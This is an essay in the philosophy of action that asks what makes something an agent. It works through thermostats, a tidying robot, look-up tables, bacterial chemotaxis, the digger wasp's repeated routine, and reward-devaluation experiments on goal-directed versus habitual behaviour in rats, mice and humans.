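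The bend in the thermostat's strip indicates that the room is cold, and it turns on the furnace. It turns on the furnace rather than ringing the doorbell because an engineer knew what the bend indicated, wanted the furnace to come on in cold rooms, and wired the strip accordingly. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of an event from its structuring cause, which set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. Here the drop in temperature is the triggering cause and the engineer's work is the structuring cause, so the engineer did the thinking that explains what the thermostat does.

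Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates what Dretske wanted instead. A bird exploring its surroundings pecks at a red pellet and finds it good to eat. After a few such meals, the visual state that goes with red pellets comes to cause pecking. The bird learned this connection because the state was correlated with red pellets, so what the state indicates helps to explain what the bird does. For this reason Dretske held that agency requires learning. This excludes thermostats, and also a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Dretske points out that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came, although botanists say that it does so "in order to" attract them.

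Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should be privileged over evolution or design. One simple reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He suggests that it might be better to require an agent to have some independence from what its designers knew. Dennett also has a more fundamental disagreement with Dretske. He has never believed that any mental states, including ours, have intrinsic meaning, so he sees no sharp contrast between people, whose states supposedly have meaning of their own, and machines, whose states supposedly get their meaning from us.

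The design stance can conceal whose purposes are involved. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) find two versions of the stance in Dennett's work, only one of which requires us to take the intentional stance towards a designer. If we predict what the alarm clock will do by asking what its maker intended, we are relying on the maker's beliefs and desires, not the clock's.

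Dretske is right about the thermostat, but his requirement gives history too much weight. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid stairs, and a factory copies it part for part. The copy has never learned anything, but it avoids the same stairs because of the same internal states, and it would swerve in the same new places. Dretske would have to say that the original acts and the copy does not, which is hard to accept when the question is what the two machines are doing now. In 1993 he concluded from his requirement that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had himself discussed learning in artificial networks.

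### The tidying robot

Pettit's example is a robot that keeps the objects on a tabletop upright. Its sensors scan the table for any glass, cup or bottle that has fallen on its side. When they detect one, the robot has to adjust to its size, shape, distance and direction, then move over, grasp it and lift it. A job with more steps makes it easier to see what each part contributes, so suppose instead that the robot works in a kitchen, picking up whatever falls on the floor and putting it in a bin.

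One of the robot's states functions as the goal of having a clear floor if it prompts the robot to clear the floor when it is not clear, and stops prompting once it is. A programmer labelling a line of code "goal" is not enough. A state functions as a representation if it comes and goes with the evidence. For example, the robot represents a spoon as lying by the stove if it is in a state that normally arises when its camera picks up a spoon there and normally lapses when the spoon has gone. If a shadow sets off the same state, the robot has made a mistake, and it should drop the state when its gripper closes on nothing.

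So a robot responds differently when the world doesn't match its goal than when the world doesn't match its representation. If there is a spoon on the floor, a robot with the goal of a clear floor tries to remove it, while a robot that merely represented the floor as clear would change its representation.

Pettit looks for two kinds of robustness in an agent's behaviour. The first is robustness across different internal realisations. The robot would still have fetched the spoon if its goal, or its information about where the spoon was, had been stored in a different chip or pattern of voltages. This is much like Dennett's point about the stockbroker, and it explains why we can say, without knowing anything about the robot's electronics, that it went to the stove because the spoon was there. This kind of robustness alone is little evidence of agency, since a thermostat's behaviour would also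 stay the same if its parts were made of different materials.

The second kind is robustness across situations. The spoon might be by the sink or under a chair, the object might be a cup instead, or someone might have moved the bin. The robot still gets the object into the bin across a good range of such changes, though no robot will cope with all of them.

This shows why an agent needs information as well as a goal to choose its means. The robot's goal, like the thirsty man's thirst, doesn't determine which way to turn. If its movement *m* depended only on its goal *g*, a robot that turned left for the spoon by the stove would also turn left for the spoon by the sink. Its movement must also depend on *r*, its representation of where things are, so *m* = f(*g*, *r*). The representation isn't enough by itself either, because a robot whose goal was to polish the spoon would use the same information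 to do something else.

Two apparent ways around this fail. A toy with a weighted base has no information, yet it stands up again however you knock it over. But gravity acting on the weight explains every case, so the toy fails Bennett's condition. The second case is a robot that sweeps the floor at random until everything happens to land in a dustpan. It doesn't know where anything is, but it needs some way to detect that the floor is clear, or it would never stop.

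The thermostat's strip likewise determines only whether it acts, not what it does, because all it can do is run the furnace. If someone leaves a window open, the furnace may burn all night, and if the oil has run out, the thermostat will still close its switch. Read literally, the working test counts the thermostat as an agent, because on and off are alternatives and the setting and the temperature determine which one occurs. But this is about the least selection there could be. The robot does much more selecting. Its designers chose its goal and built its sensors. Even if Dretske is right that its purposes came from them, they didn't know that a spoon would fall by the stove this afternoon, and they didn't choose the robot's route around the chair.

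### The puppet and the look-up table

Peacocke and Block each described a thing that would behave perfectly but seems to be organised in the wrong way to be an agent. Their examples challenge the view, which the discussion so far may suggest, that an agent is simply something that behaves appropriately across enough situations.

Peacocke describes a body that moves just as a person would but has no brain of its own, because controllers elsewhere operate it remotely. In the kitchen, this could be a hollow robot with a camera and a radio link. A hidden operator watches the picture and steers the robot to the spoon, round the chair and over to the bin. It would be a mistake to credit this robot with the goal of a clear floor, however robust its behaviour is across situations, because its movements depend on the operator's goals, which could change if someone paid the operator to leave the spoon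 alone.

The puppet isn't an agent because its goal and information belong to somebody else, who is already an agent. The distance between the body and its controls doesn't matter. If we moved the original robot's processor to the next room and connected it by radio, the robot would be no less an agent.

Block's 1981 example, a machine with no hidden operator, was aimed at the Turing Test. List explains that the test replaces the question of whether machines can think with whether a computer could pass for an intelligent agent in conversation. Block's programmers write out every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in the machine. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

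We can imagine a tidying robot that chooses its movements from a table listing the next movement for every possible sequence of camera readings. If the camera can give any of 1,000 readings each second, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences after ten seconds, so no one could fill in the whole table. But if someone did, and filled it in correctly, the robot would do exactly what Pettit's robot does.

But nothing inside it serves as a goal or a representation. To make Pettit's robot put things in the sink instead of the bin, we would change one state, and its behaviour would change accordingly in every situation. To do the same with the table, we would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries. The entry for a spoon by the stove has no connection with the entry for a spoon slightly further to the left, except that the same people wrote both. They had already worked out what to do in every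 case, and the machine only has to find the right line. Dretske's complaint about the thermostat applies fully here, since the thermostat is more or less a look-up table with three lines: turn on at 66 degrees or below, turn off at 70 or above, and change nothing in between.

The puppet and the table are counterexamples to the claim that behaving like an agent is all there is to being one. If Dennett means his definition strictly, he has to count the table as a believer. The table example supports the opposite view, that we should ascribe beliefs and desires only to something with the right internal states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the causal theory of action hold this view.

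Behaviour can still be good evidence. Dennett argues that adding even ten per cent to what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, so a brain that copes with as much as ours does must have some compact and general way of representing things. His criterion looks shallow, but he can therefore say that it
severely constrains what goes on inside a believer. Nobody will ever meet a complete look-up table for tidying a kitchen, but small tables are easy to build, and a robot tested only with the same ten spoons in the same ten places may be using one. A tester can find out by dropping something the designers never thought of, or by changing the goal and seeing whether the rest of the behaviour changes to suit.

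## A bacterium swimming towards food

Dretske objected that an engineer had already done the thermostat's thinking. Nobody designed *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and it has no brain or nerves. Yet if one side of a drop of water has more food, the *E. coli* will drift to that side. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and they know in great detail how it works.

### Running and tumbling

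*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line, a movement called a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell turns in place, which is called a tumble. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* gives average durations of about one second for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble, and a swimming speed of about 20 micrometres per second. After a tumble, the cell swims in a new direction that is largely random but tends to be somewhat closer to the old one than if it were completely random.

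The cell therefore can't steer towards food and can only vary how long it swims before tumbling. It tends to tumble later when the concentration of food is rising, so it swims further up the gradient than down it. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* cites earlier studies in which runs up a gradient lasted about 1.5 times as long as runs down it. If an upward run lasts 1.5 seconds and a downward run lasts one second, the cell gains 10 micrometres from each pair. The bias is easy to miss in a single cell. In the paper's own measurements of 23 individual cells, some showed no difference between upward and downward runs.

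*Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* points out that a swimming bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends. The bacterium has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago.

*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the chemistry. Inside the cell, an enzyme called CheA sits against receptors in the membrane and, when active, passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate group binds to a flagellar motor and makes it turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate, which ends the effect. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the motors reverse less often and the run continues.

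With only this machinery, the cell would tumble less wherever food was plentiful, even while swimming away from where it was most concentrated. It also needs a record of the recent past, which it keeps on its receptors. One enzyme slowly adds chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. When food binds and CheA becomes less active, the enzyme that removes the tags becomes less active too. The tags build up and gradually bring CheA back to its usual level of activity. Because this takes time, the number of tags reflects the food concentration a few seconds earlier. The Dutch research organisation NWO-I's *Dynamics of a microbe's memory revealed by light* (2010) calls this a short-term memory.

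*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) measured how far back the comparison goes. Food that the cell met in the past second made it more likely to keep running, while food from the three seconds before that made it less likely. Roughly:

tendency to keep running = (food in the last second) − (food in the previous three seconds)

with each term suitably weighted. Mutants that could not add or remove methyl groups still responded to the past second in much the same way, but they made no short-term comparison with the seconds before it. Even in normal cells the chemistry takes longer than four seconds to readjust fully. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, put the adaptation time at about seven seconds for the amino acid aspartate.

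### How little information is enough

A cell would need one bit of information per run to know, before each tumble, whether it is swimming up or down the gradient. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) found in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* that in shallow gradients a cell gets about a hundredth of a bit per second. They combined measurements of how cells swim with measurements of how CheA responds in cells held still. From these they calculated the fastest a cell could climb with that little information, and found that real cells climbed at about 66 per cent of that speed. In the steepest gradient they tested, real cells climbed at less than two micrometres per second.

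Bacteria capture far less information than physics allows. In 2024, Mattingly and colleagues calculated how much a perfect detector could learn from food molecules arriving at random, and their experiments showed that cells in shallow gradients captured about a hundredth of that or less. Noise in the cell's own signalling accounts for most of the loss.

The bacterium therefore gathers information, holds it for a few seconds and uses it, which is all that cognitive capacity requires. Whether it performs selective acts is less clear. It has two options, to tumble now or to keep running, but its information only shifts the odds of each. A given tumble would very probably have happened anyway, so we can rarely say that the cell tumbled at that moment because the food was getting scarcer, though we can say this about the pattern over many runs. By contrast, the woman's wants and beliefs explained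 the particular movement of her hand when she turned on the light.

Nothing in this process resembles deliberation, because no state of the cell represents a tumble it might make or where that tumble might lead.

### Does the bacterium want food?

Davidson argued in 1982 that no creature without language can want or think anything, so a bacterium can't want food or think there is more ahead. Tomczyk (2024) sets out Davidson's reasoning in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. In Davidson's view, to think is to take an attitude towards a content, for example by accepting or doubting it. Nobody can do that without the concepts of truth and falsity, and only someone who exchanges meanings with other speakers has those concepts. Davidson also held that an agent must do something intentionally, which takes beliefs and desires, so his view implies that only language users are agents.

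The argument's weak step is the claim that having a belief requires having the concept of a false belief. A dog digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing, and tries the next flower bed. The dog was mistaken and corrected itself, but it didn't need to think about truth to do so. If dogs can have beliefs, then lacking language doesn't disqualify bacteria.

Kim Sterelny offers a better reason, according to Metapsychology's review of his *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*. He thinks an organism that relies on a single cue merely detects a feature of its surroundings, because it is easy to trick. It represents the feature only if it can track it through several channels. *E. coli* is easy to trick. In the 2021 experiments, the cells climbed gradients of methyl-aspartate, a chemical that resembles aspartate but is useless to them as food.

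Sterelny draws a similar contrast between drives and desires. *The benefits of rule following* explains that a desire-based organism consults an explicit internal state about what it ought to do, while a drive-based one reacts by reflex. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) reports that Sterelny considers drives "winner-take-all", meaning that the strongest one alone determines what the animal does. A thirsty antelope with only drives would go straight to the water, but one with preferences might take a longer path to avoid lions. Sterelny thinks preferences evolved as creatures gained more ways to respond to a situation. A bacterium that can only run or tumble would have little use for them.

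The blog finds "an air of stipulation" in the claim that balancing several motives requires representation, and Pollon (2019) gives evidence for this suspicion in *Agency in the Natural World*. Very simple organisms, including a single-celled alga, move towards whatever place is best overall, given several needs that often conflict. *E. coli* also has more than one need. *Bacterial aerotaxis* lists five kinds of receptor, including one that responds to the cell's energy level, and all five act on the tumbling machinery through CheA.

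*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* goes further and treats chemotaxis as a natural form of deliberation, in which the organism weighs several goals and chooses a combination of them. This stretches the word "deliberation" too far. Kitchen scales also combine several influences into one movement, and we don't say that they deliberate. Reasoned selection requires the agent to treat something as counting for or against an option, and a bacterium has no way to do that.

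If the bacterium has neither beliefs nor desires, it is not an intentional agent, but it could still be a simpler kind of agent. *Primitive agency and natural norms* (Burge 2009) defends a kind of agency that does not depend on representation. Burge thinks we can always find a way to describe a simple sensor as correct or mistaken, but he regards such descriptions of thermostats and plants as trivial because they do nothing to explain what happens (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Origins of Objectivity*). Describing the tags on the bacterium's receptors this way seems trivial too, because their chemistry explains their effects without reference to error.

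Burge holds that a primitive organism's behaviour is action when it comes from the organism's central behavioural capacities. Pollon asks what makes a capacity central, considers whether it might be a link to the cell nucleus or to a central nervous system, and concludes that no evidence could refute Burge's account. *E. coli* has no nucleus or nervous system, so neither suggestion would help identify central capacities in it.

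### Minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives conditions that are easier to apply. It starts with the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. It derives three conditions from this idea, called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because it suits us to group them. If an agent's boundaries always depended on an observer, the observer would need another observer to be an individual, and so on forever. *E. coli* makes its own boundary. Its chemical reactions build and repair a membrane, and the membrane keeps those reactions together.

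Asymmetry means that the system itself modulates its exchange with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues considered requiring the agent to supply the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. They also considered looking for statistical signs of who is influencing what. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way for most of the descent. The difference is that the diver brought about the conditions under which gravity took over. With S for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment, they write:

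dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

In the equations for S and E, agent and environment change each other symmetrically under a set of conditions Q. The equation for p breaks the symmetry, because during some period T the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p. These include whether there is ground under the diver's feet and which way the bacterium's flagella are turning. The surrounding water affects the cell all the time, but the cell changes which water it meets next by running or tumbling.

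Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not directed at anything, so they are not her actions. Asymmetry is also necessary. When a cat moves her kitten closer to warm it, the kitten's need is met without the kitten doing anything.

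A thermostat's standard comes from us, but Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a bacterium's comes from its need to maintain itself. A stone can last for centuries without doing anything, whereas a cell falls apart unless its reactions keep replacing its parts, which takes energy and materials from outside. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell whether or not anybody is watching. If it fails to find food, it fails at something its own existence depends on. They define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its exchange with its environment according to norms set by the conditions of its own survival.

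A bacterium swimming towards food does more than keep itself going. Tomczyk compares it with a candle flame, which also forms a unity that interacts with its surroundings. A flame draws in the air and wax it needs, but it does nothing to find more when the wax runs low.

Methyl-aspartate complicates the example of the bacterium. A cell that swims towards this useless chemical fails by its own standard, which helps the account, because a goal-directed system ought to be able to fail. But it also shows that the machinery for detecting aspartate works without registering whether the cell is getting fed. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the agent as a whole must do the regulating, rather than a subsystem that follows a fixed norm whatever state the organism is in. They leave open what to say about reflexes. Perhaps this is why their example is a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism.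 The receptor for the cell's energy level fits that description much better than the one for aspartate. Taken strictly, then, the same cell might act when it responds to its energy level and merely react when it responds to aspartate, which is an odd distinction because its flagella do the same thing in both cases.

### Is it only a chemical thermostat?

The methyl groups bring CheA back to a set level of activity, much as a thermostat brings a room back to a set temperature. A single generalisation also covers the cell's response to aspartate: it tumbles less when the concentration rises. By Bennett's unity condition, we should therefore not explain such behaviour by a goal and beliefs. The bacterium's memory makes little difference, because an engineer could easily build a thermostat that responds to how fast the room is cooling. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical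 environments* reports that researchers have recently demonstrated chemotaxis in artificial microswimmers, so it is not unique to living things.

Fulda thinks this objection rests on a false choice. If we assume that agency requires cognition, we must either dismiss bacteria as automata or credit them with full-blown cognition. He proposes instead that agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities an environment offers an organism. He argues that bacteria can do this and are too adaptive to be mere machines, although they lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. This middle position is attractive, but adaptiveness alone can't support it, because the tidying robot is a machine and adapts to far more kinds of change than *E. coli* does.

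Potter and Mitchell (2022) rightly object to a different assumption, that once we have found the mechanisms inside an organism, the organism itself plays no further causal role. Discovering CheA doesn't rule out that bacteria act, just as discovering motor nerves doesn't rule out that people act. But discovering the metal strip in a thermostat doesn't rule out that the thermostat acts either, so this reply gives us no reason to treat bacteria and thermostats differently.

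Self-maintenance does give us a reason to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat. A bacterium that fails to find food starves, whereas a thermostat's failure harms only the householder, who gets cold. This answers Dretske's worry about whose purposes are involved, but it doesn't make the bacterium any more selective. Suppose we fit a thermostat with a battery that dies if the room gets too cold. The thermostat's survival now depends on its success, but it switches the furnace on and off exactly as before. Unlike a cell, it still doesn't rebuild itself, but its switching would be no more selective if it did.

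So the bacterium has a better claim than the thermostat to a goal of its own, but its selection of actions is about as limited. It narrowly passes the working test for an agent in the broadest sense.

### Must an agent be alive?

If a system's own goals come from maintaining itself, perhaps only living things can be agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the account of minimal agency this way, as requiring metabolism and so excluding artificial systems. However, Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. The processes that sustain one another could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions.

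Tomczyk agrees that agents need not be alive, and supports this with systems that are only partly alive. One example is a person using a sensory substitution device, such as one that turns camera images into sounds for someone who can't see. Moving the camera changes the sounds, which guide the person's next movement. Tomczyk thinks the person and the device form one system that meets all three conditions, although the system as a whole is not alive. She makes a similar case for some groups.

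On the other side, Tomczyk reports that an artefact has only the boundaries its designer gave it, and that only living things currently sustain themselves. She quotes Fred Cummins's remark that "with life, value leaks in". She concedes that in her own examples it is the living person who satisfies the conditions of asymmetry and normativity.

This concession is more damaging than she allows. Only the person would still have goals if the two were separated. The example shows at most that an agent can have parts that aren't alive, which we already knew from people with artificial legs. Tomczyk also follows Cummins in letting the observer's interests help decide where a system ends. Cummins points out that if we treat the cat and her kitten as one system, that system is warming itself. But the individuality condition was meant to exclude boundaries that depend on how somebody chooses to look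 at things.

A simpler argument for her conclusion is that the argument from self-maintenance doesn't depend on cells or carbon. A machine that had to find its own fuel and replace its own worn parts, and that fell to pieces if it failed, would have as much at stake as a bacterium. Tomczyk expects an autonomous artificial system to function just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense. Someone could insist that such a machine was alive, but the dispute would be mostly about the word "alive".

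It is harder to say whether an agent's goals must come from self-maintenance. A hunger striker is still an agent when she acts against her own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that people maintain habits and identities as well as bodies, and that the striker is maintaining a commitment. But if a commitment is enough, it is less clear why the tidying robot's standing goal of a clear floor is not. They would answer that the robot's goal came from outside, but so do many human goals. A nurse who checks the patients on her list is no less an agent because somebody else wrote the list. Self-maintenance may well explain how goals first arose in a world without designers, but it doesn't follow that every later agent must have got its goals the same way.

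## A wasp that repeats itself and a rat that stops pressing a lever

A bacterium can only swim on or tumble, but a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* can do many more things, in an order that looks planned. She digs a burrow, hunts down a cricket and stings it, paralysing but not killing it. Then she drags it into the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the entrance and flies off. The grubs have fresh food when they hatch.

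According to a well-known story, a simple trick shows that the wasp isn't planning. She normally leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes into the burrow alone, comes back up and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and goes down alone again. She will supposedly do this forty times without pulling it straight in.

If the story is right, the wasp is following a fixed routine. She is directed at a result, a burrow with a cricket in it, and she notices that the cricket has moved, but this only sends her back to an earlier step. Nothing she perceives leads her to take the better option she has.

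### The story and the wasps

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the wasp became famous. Wooldridge, an engineer, described her in a 1963 book about the brain and compared her behaviour to a set of computer subroutines. Dennett quoted the passage in 1973 and again in *Elbow Room* (1984), where the wasp illustrates the fear that we too run through routines, only less obviously. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

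The French naturalist Henri Fabre had devised the trick and published his results in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went down alone every time. The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as stubborn. He then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away. After two or three rounds, the first wasp he tested there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. The next day, in another place, he found a wasp that fell for the trick every time. Fabre concluded that the stubborn wasps were the normal ones. Keijzer notes that Fabre gave no reason for this conclusion, though it suited his view that insects act from instinct and never from reasoning.

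George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, repeated the experiment with a species that hunts grasshoppers. Their wasp went down alone four times and then took the grasshopper straight in. In later tests she took it straight in after four moves on one day and after seven on another. A popular 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge listed this book among his references but retold only the first half. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

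Later studies also gave mixed results. Baerends found that a related caterpillar-hunting wasp would repeat herself up to twenty times before she stopped going down first. In 1959 Walter Teschner tested another species, which stopped after three or four repetitions. In the most thorough test, in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions in random order. Twelve wasps went down again every time, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

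So the usual story isn't true of wasps in general, but this doesn't show that the wasps that broke the pattern had worked out what to do. A routine can include a step that drops out after enough repetitions, just as an automated phone line may transfer you to a person after your third wrong answer. A wasp with such a routine would eventually break the pattern without understanding what going down was for.

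Repeating the visit also doesn't show that the twelve wasps were incapable of anything else. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, adds that people who behave compulsively can still be intentional agents, such as the woman who checks her lights five times before bed. An agent must be able to behave flexibly, but it need not do so every time.

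Baerends found much better evidence that a wasp holds and uses information. His wasps looked after several nests at once, and visited each without food before bringing any. When he changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial plaster nest, the wasp adjusted her deliveries to what she had found on her inspection, even a day later. But this doesn't show whether she brings caterpillars for the sake of what they will do. We can test whether an animal acts for the sake of a result by changing how much the result is worth to it.

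### Spoiling the food

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food. It may press because it wants food and knows that pressing brings it. Or each reward may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses at the sight of the lever, with no thought of food. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so we can't tell which is right by watching it press. Their predictions differ if the food becomes worthless to the rat.

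In two experiments, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made the rats averse to one of the foods by pairing it with illness, induced by an injection of lithium chloride. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food. Both groups could then press the lever again, but pressing brought no food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

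The free food makes this a much better experiment because both groups had been ill and had become averse to a food they had eaten during training. The difference in pressing therefore can't be explained by illness putting only one group off eating, or off the whole apparatus. Adams and Dickinson also showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, using later tests in which the rats learned to press again, so a weaker aversion in the control group can't explain the difference either.

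The rat gets no food during the test because the food itself could teach it to stop pressing. If the lever still delivered food, a rat that pressed out of routine would taste something disgusting, soon learn to stop, and end up behaving just like a rat that knew what pressing was for. Without food, the rat can't learn this during the test, and it has never pressed the lever and got food it disliked. If it presses less, it must be drawing on two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

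When rats are tested without food, they gradually stop pressing the lever, which is a good reason to keep the test short. The decline affects both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

### Knowledge and value

Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on both the animal's knowledge of what the act brings about and how much the animal values that outcome now. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* pairs each criterion with an experiment. Devaluation, as in Adams and Dickinson's study, tests the second by changing the value of the outcome. Contingency degradation tests the first by changing what the act achieves. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenters start delivering the same food whether or not it presses. The rat then presses less, even though the food is as good as before.

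We can put the two criteria together in a simple formula:

gain from pressing = [p(food, if the rat presses) − p(food, if it does not)] × value of the food now

Suppose pressing raises the chance of food in the next minute from 0 to 0.5, and the food is worth 10 to the rat. The gain from pressing is 0.5 × 10, or 5. If free deliveries raise the chance of food without pressing to 0.5 as well, the gain falls to zero. If instead the rat has become averse to the food, so that its value is −10, the gain is −5. These numbers illustrate the claim that a goal-directed rat's pressing responds to changes in both the food's value and how much pressing raises the chance of getting it, whether or not the rat does any arithmetic. A habit, in the psychologists' sense, responds to neither change until new experience alters it.

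The two factors correspond closely to the premises of Davidson's practical syllogism, that an outcome is desirable and that a certain act will bring it about. If either premise becomes false and the animal learns this, it should perform the act less often. This is why the criteria are a reasonable observable version of reasoned selection. What the rat has learned about the food now counts against pressing, in the sense that it makes the rat press less because of what pressing would bring. *E. coli* doesn't show this kind of adjustment when it swims up a gradient of a chemical it can't eat. Because the test needs only behaviour, we can give it to a learning program as well as to a rat.

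A rat that presses less after its food has been paired with illness may not know that *pressing* brings food. It may dislike the lever because it associates the lever with the food and the food with illness. A better design gives the rat a single lever to push left for one food and right for another, and pairs only one of the foods with illness. If the rat then pushes less in the direction that earns that food, but not in the other direction, disliking the lever can't be the explanation.

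Even a rat that passed this version might not weigh reasons as reasons. O'Brien describes a hungry cat stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches. The cat takes fright, retreats and lies down to wait. We can suppose it never judges that going on would be a mistake, or even recognises that it has more than one option. Its fear leads directly to its retreat. O'Brien contrasts the cat with a child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and stops because she thinks the apple belongs to her friend and taking it would be wrong. The child treats a fact as a reason, and she thinks others could criticise her for ignoring it.

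The devaluation test doesn't show whether a rat is like the cat or like the child. It shows that the rat's behaviour changes as it would if the rat were weighing considerations, but not that the rat thinks of anything as a consideration. Nor does it test for reflection on one's own motives, which Frankfurt thought set persons apart. O'Brien seems right to suggest that we could use the capacity to respond to reasons as such to pick out one kind of intentional agent, without requiring it of all of them. There is a good case that the rat that stops pressing acts on something like a belief and a desire, which is much more than following a fixed routine.

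### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had little training in pressing a lever for food with rats that had a great deal. According to *Investigating habits*, rats whose training stopped soon after they learned the task pressed less once the food had been paired with illness, while rats trained for much longer kept pressing. Their pressing seemed to have become a habit that no longer depended on the value of the food.

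Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in mice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, they trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, some mice had two daily sessions and others had seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for, and before another, as much as it liked of the other flavour. The mice with less training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for, while those with more training pressed about equally in both tests.

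Manusky and colleagues then reversed the effect of pressing the lever. The drink now came every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the clock, so a mouse got the most by leaving the lever alone. The mice with more training pressed more and earned fewer drinks than the others. But when the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, heavily trained mice again responded both to the value of the drink and to the reversal. This suggests that long training had not destroyed their capacity for goal-directed action, and that an animal acting out of habit may still be able to act otherwise.

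When a mouse presses a lever out of habit, the press may still be its own action in Frankfurt's sense, if the mouse guides its paw to the lever and would correct a miss. But the mouse isn't choosing the press for its expected result.

Long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that behaviour remained goal-directed after extensive training in many studies, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. One possible explanation is that an animal with only one thing to do does it so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't, and so loses track of the difference its action makes. An animal that switches between two actions keeps learning what each one brings.

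The effect has been even harder to reproduce in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had people spend either one or three days pressing keys to earn two snacks. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five attempts to produce habits through long training, two of them with Tricomi's task, and all five failed. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three more experiments, in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later less likely. People with three days of training cut back just as much as people with less.

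Two other teams, one led by Pool and the other by Gera, also found no effect of longer training with Tricomi's task. But most of their participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after either amount of training, and the teams concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it during the test, and they may have wanted it for later.

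To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After training, one of the two outcomes started to cost participants money instead of earning it. Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed theirs a little. Longer training, if anything, made people more responsive, since 40 of the 52 people with three days of training were in the responsive group, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. People who still rated the devalued outcome as relatively pleasant tended to change their behaviour less. This correlation was modest (0.32), but the researchers found similar, somewhat weaker correlations when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams.

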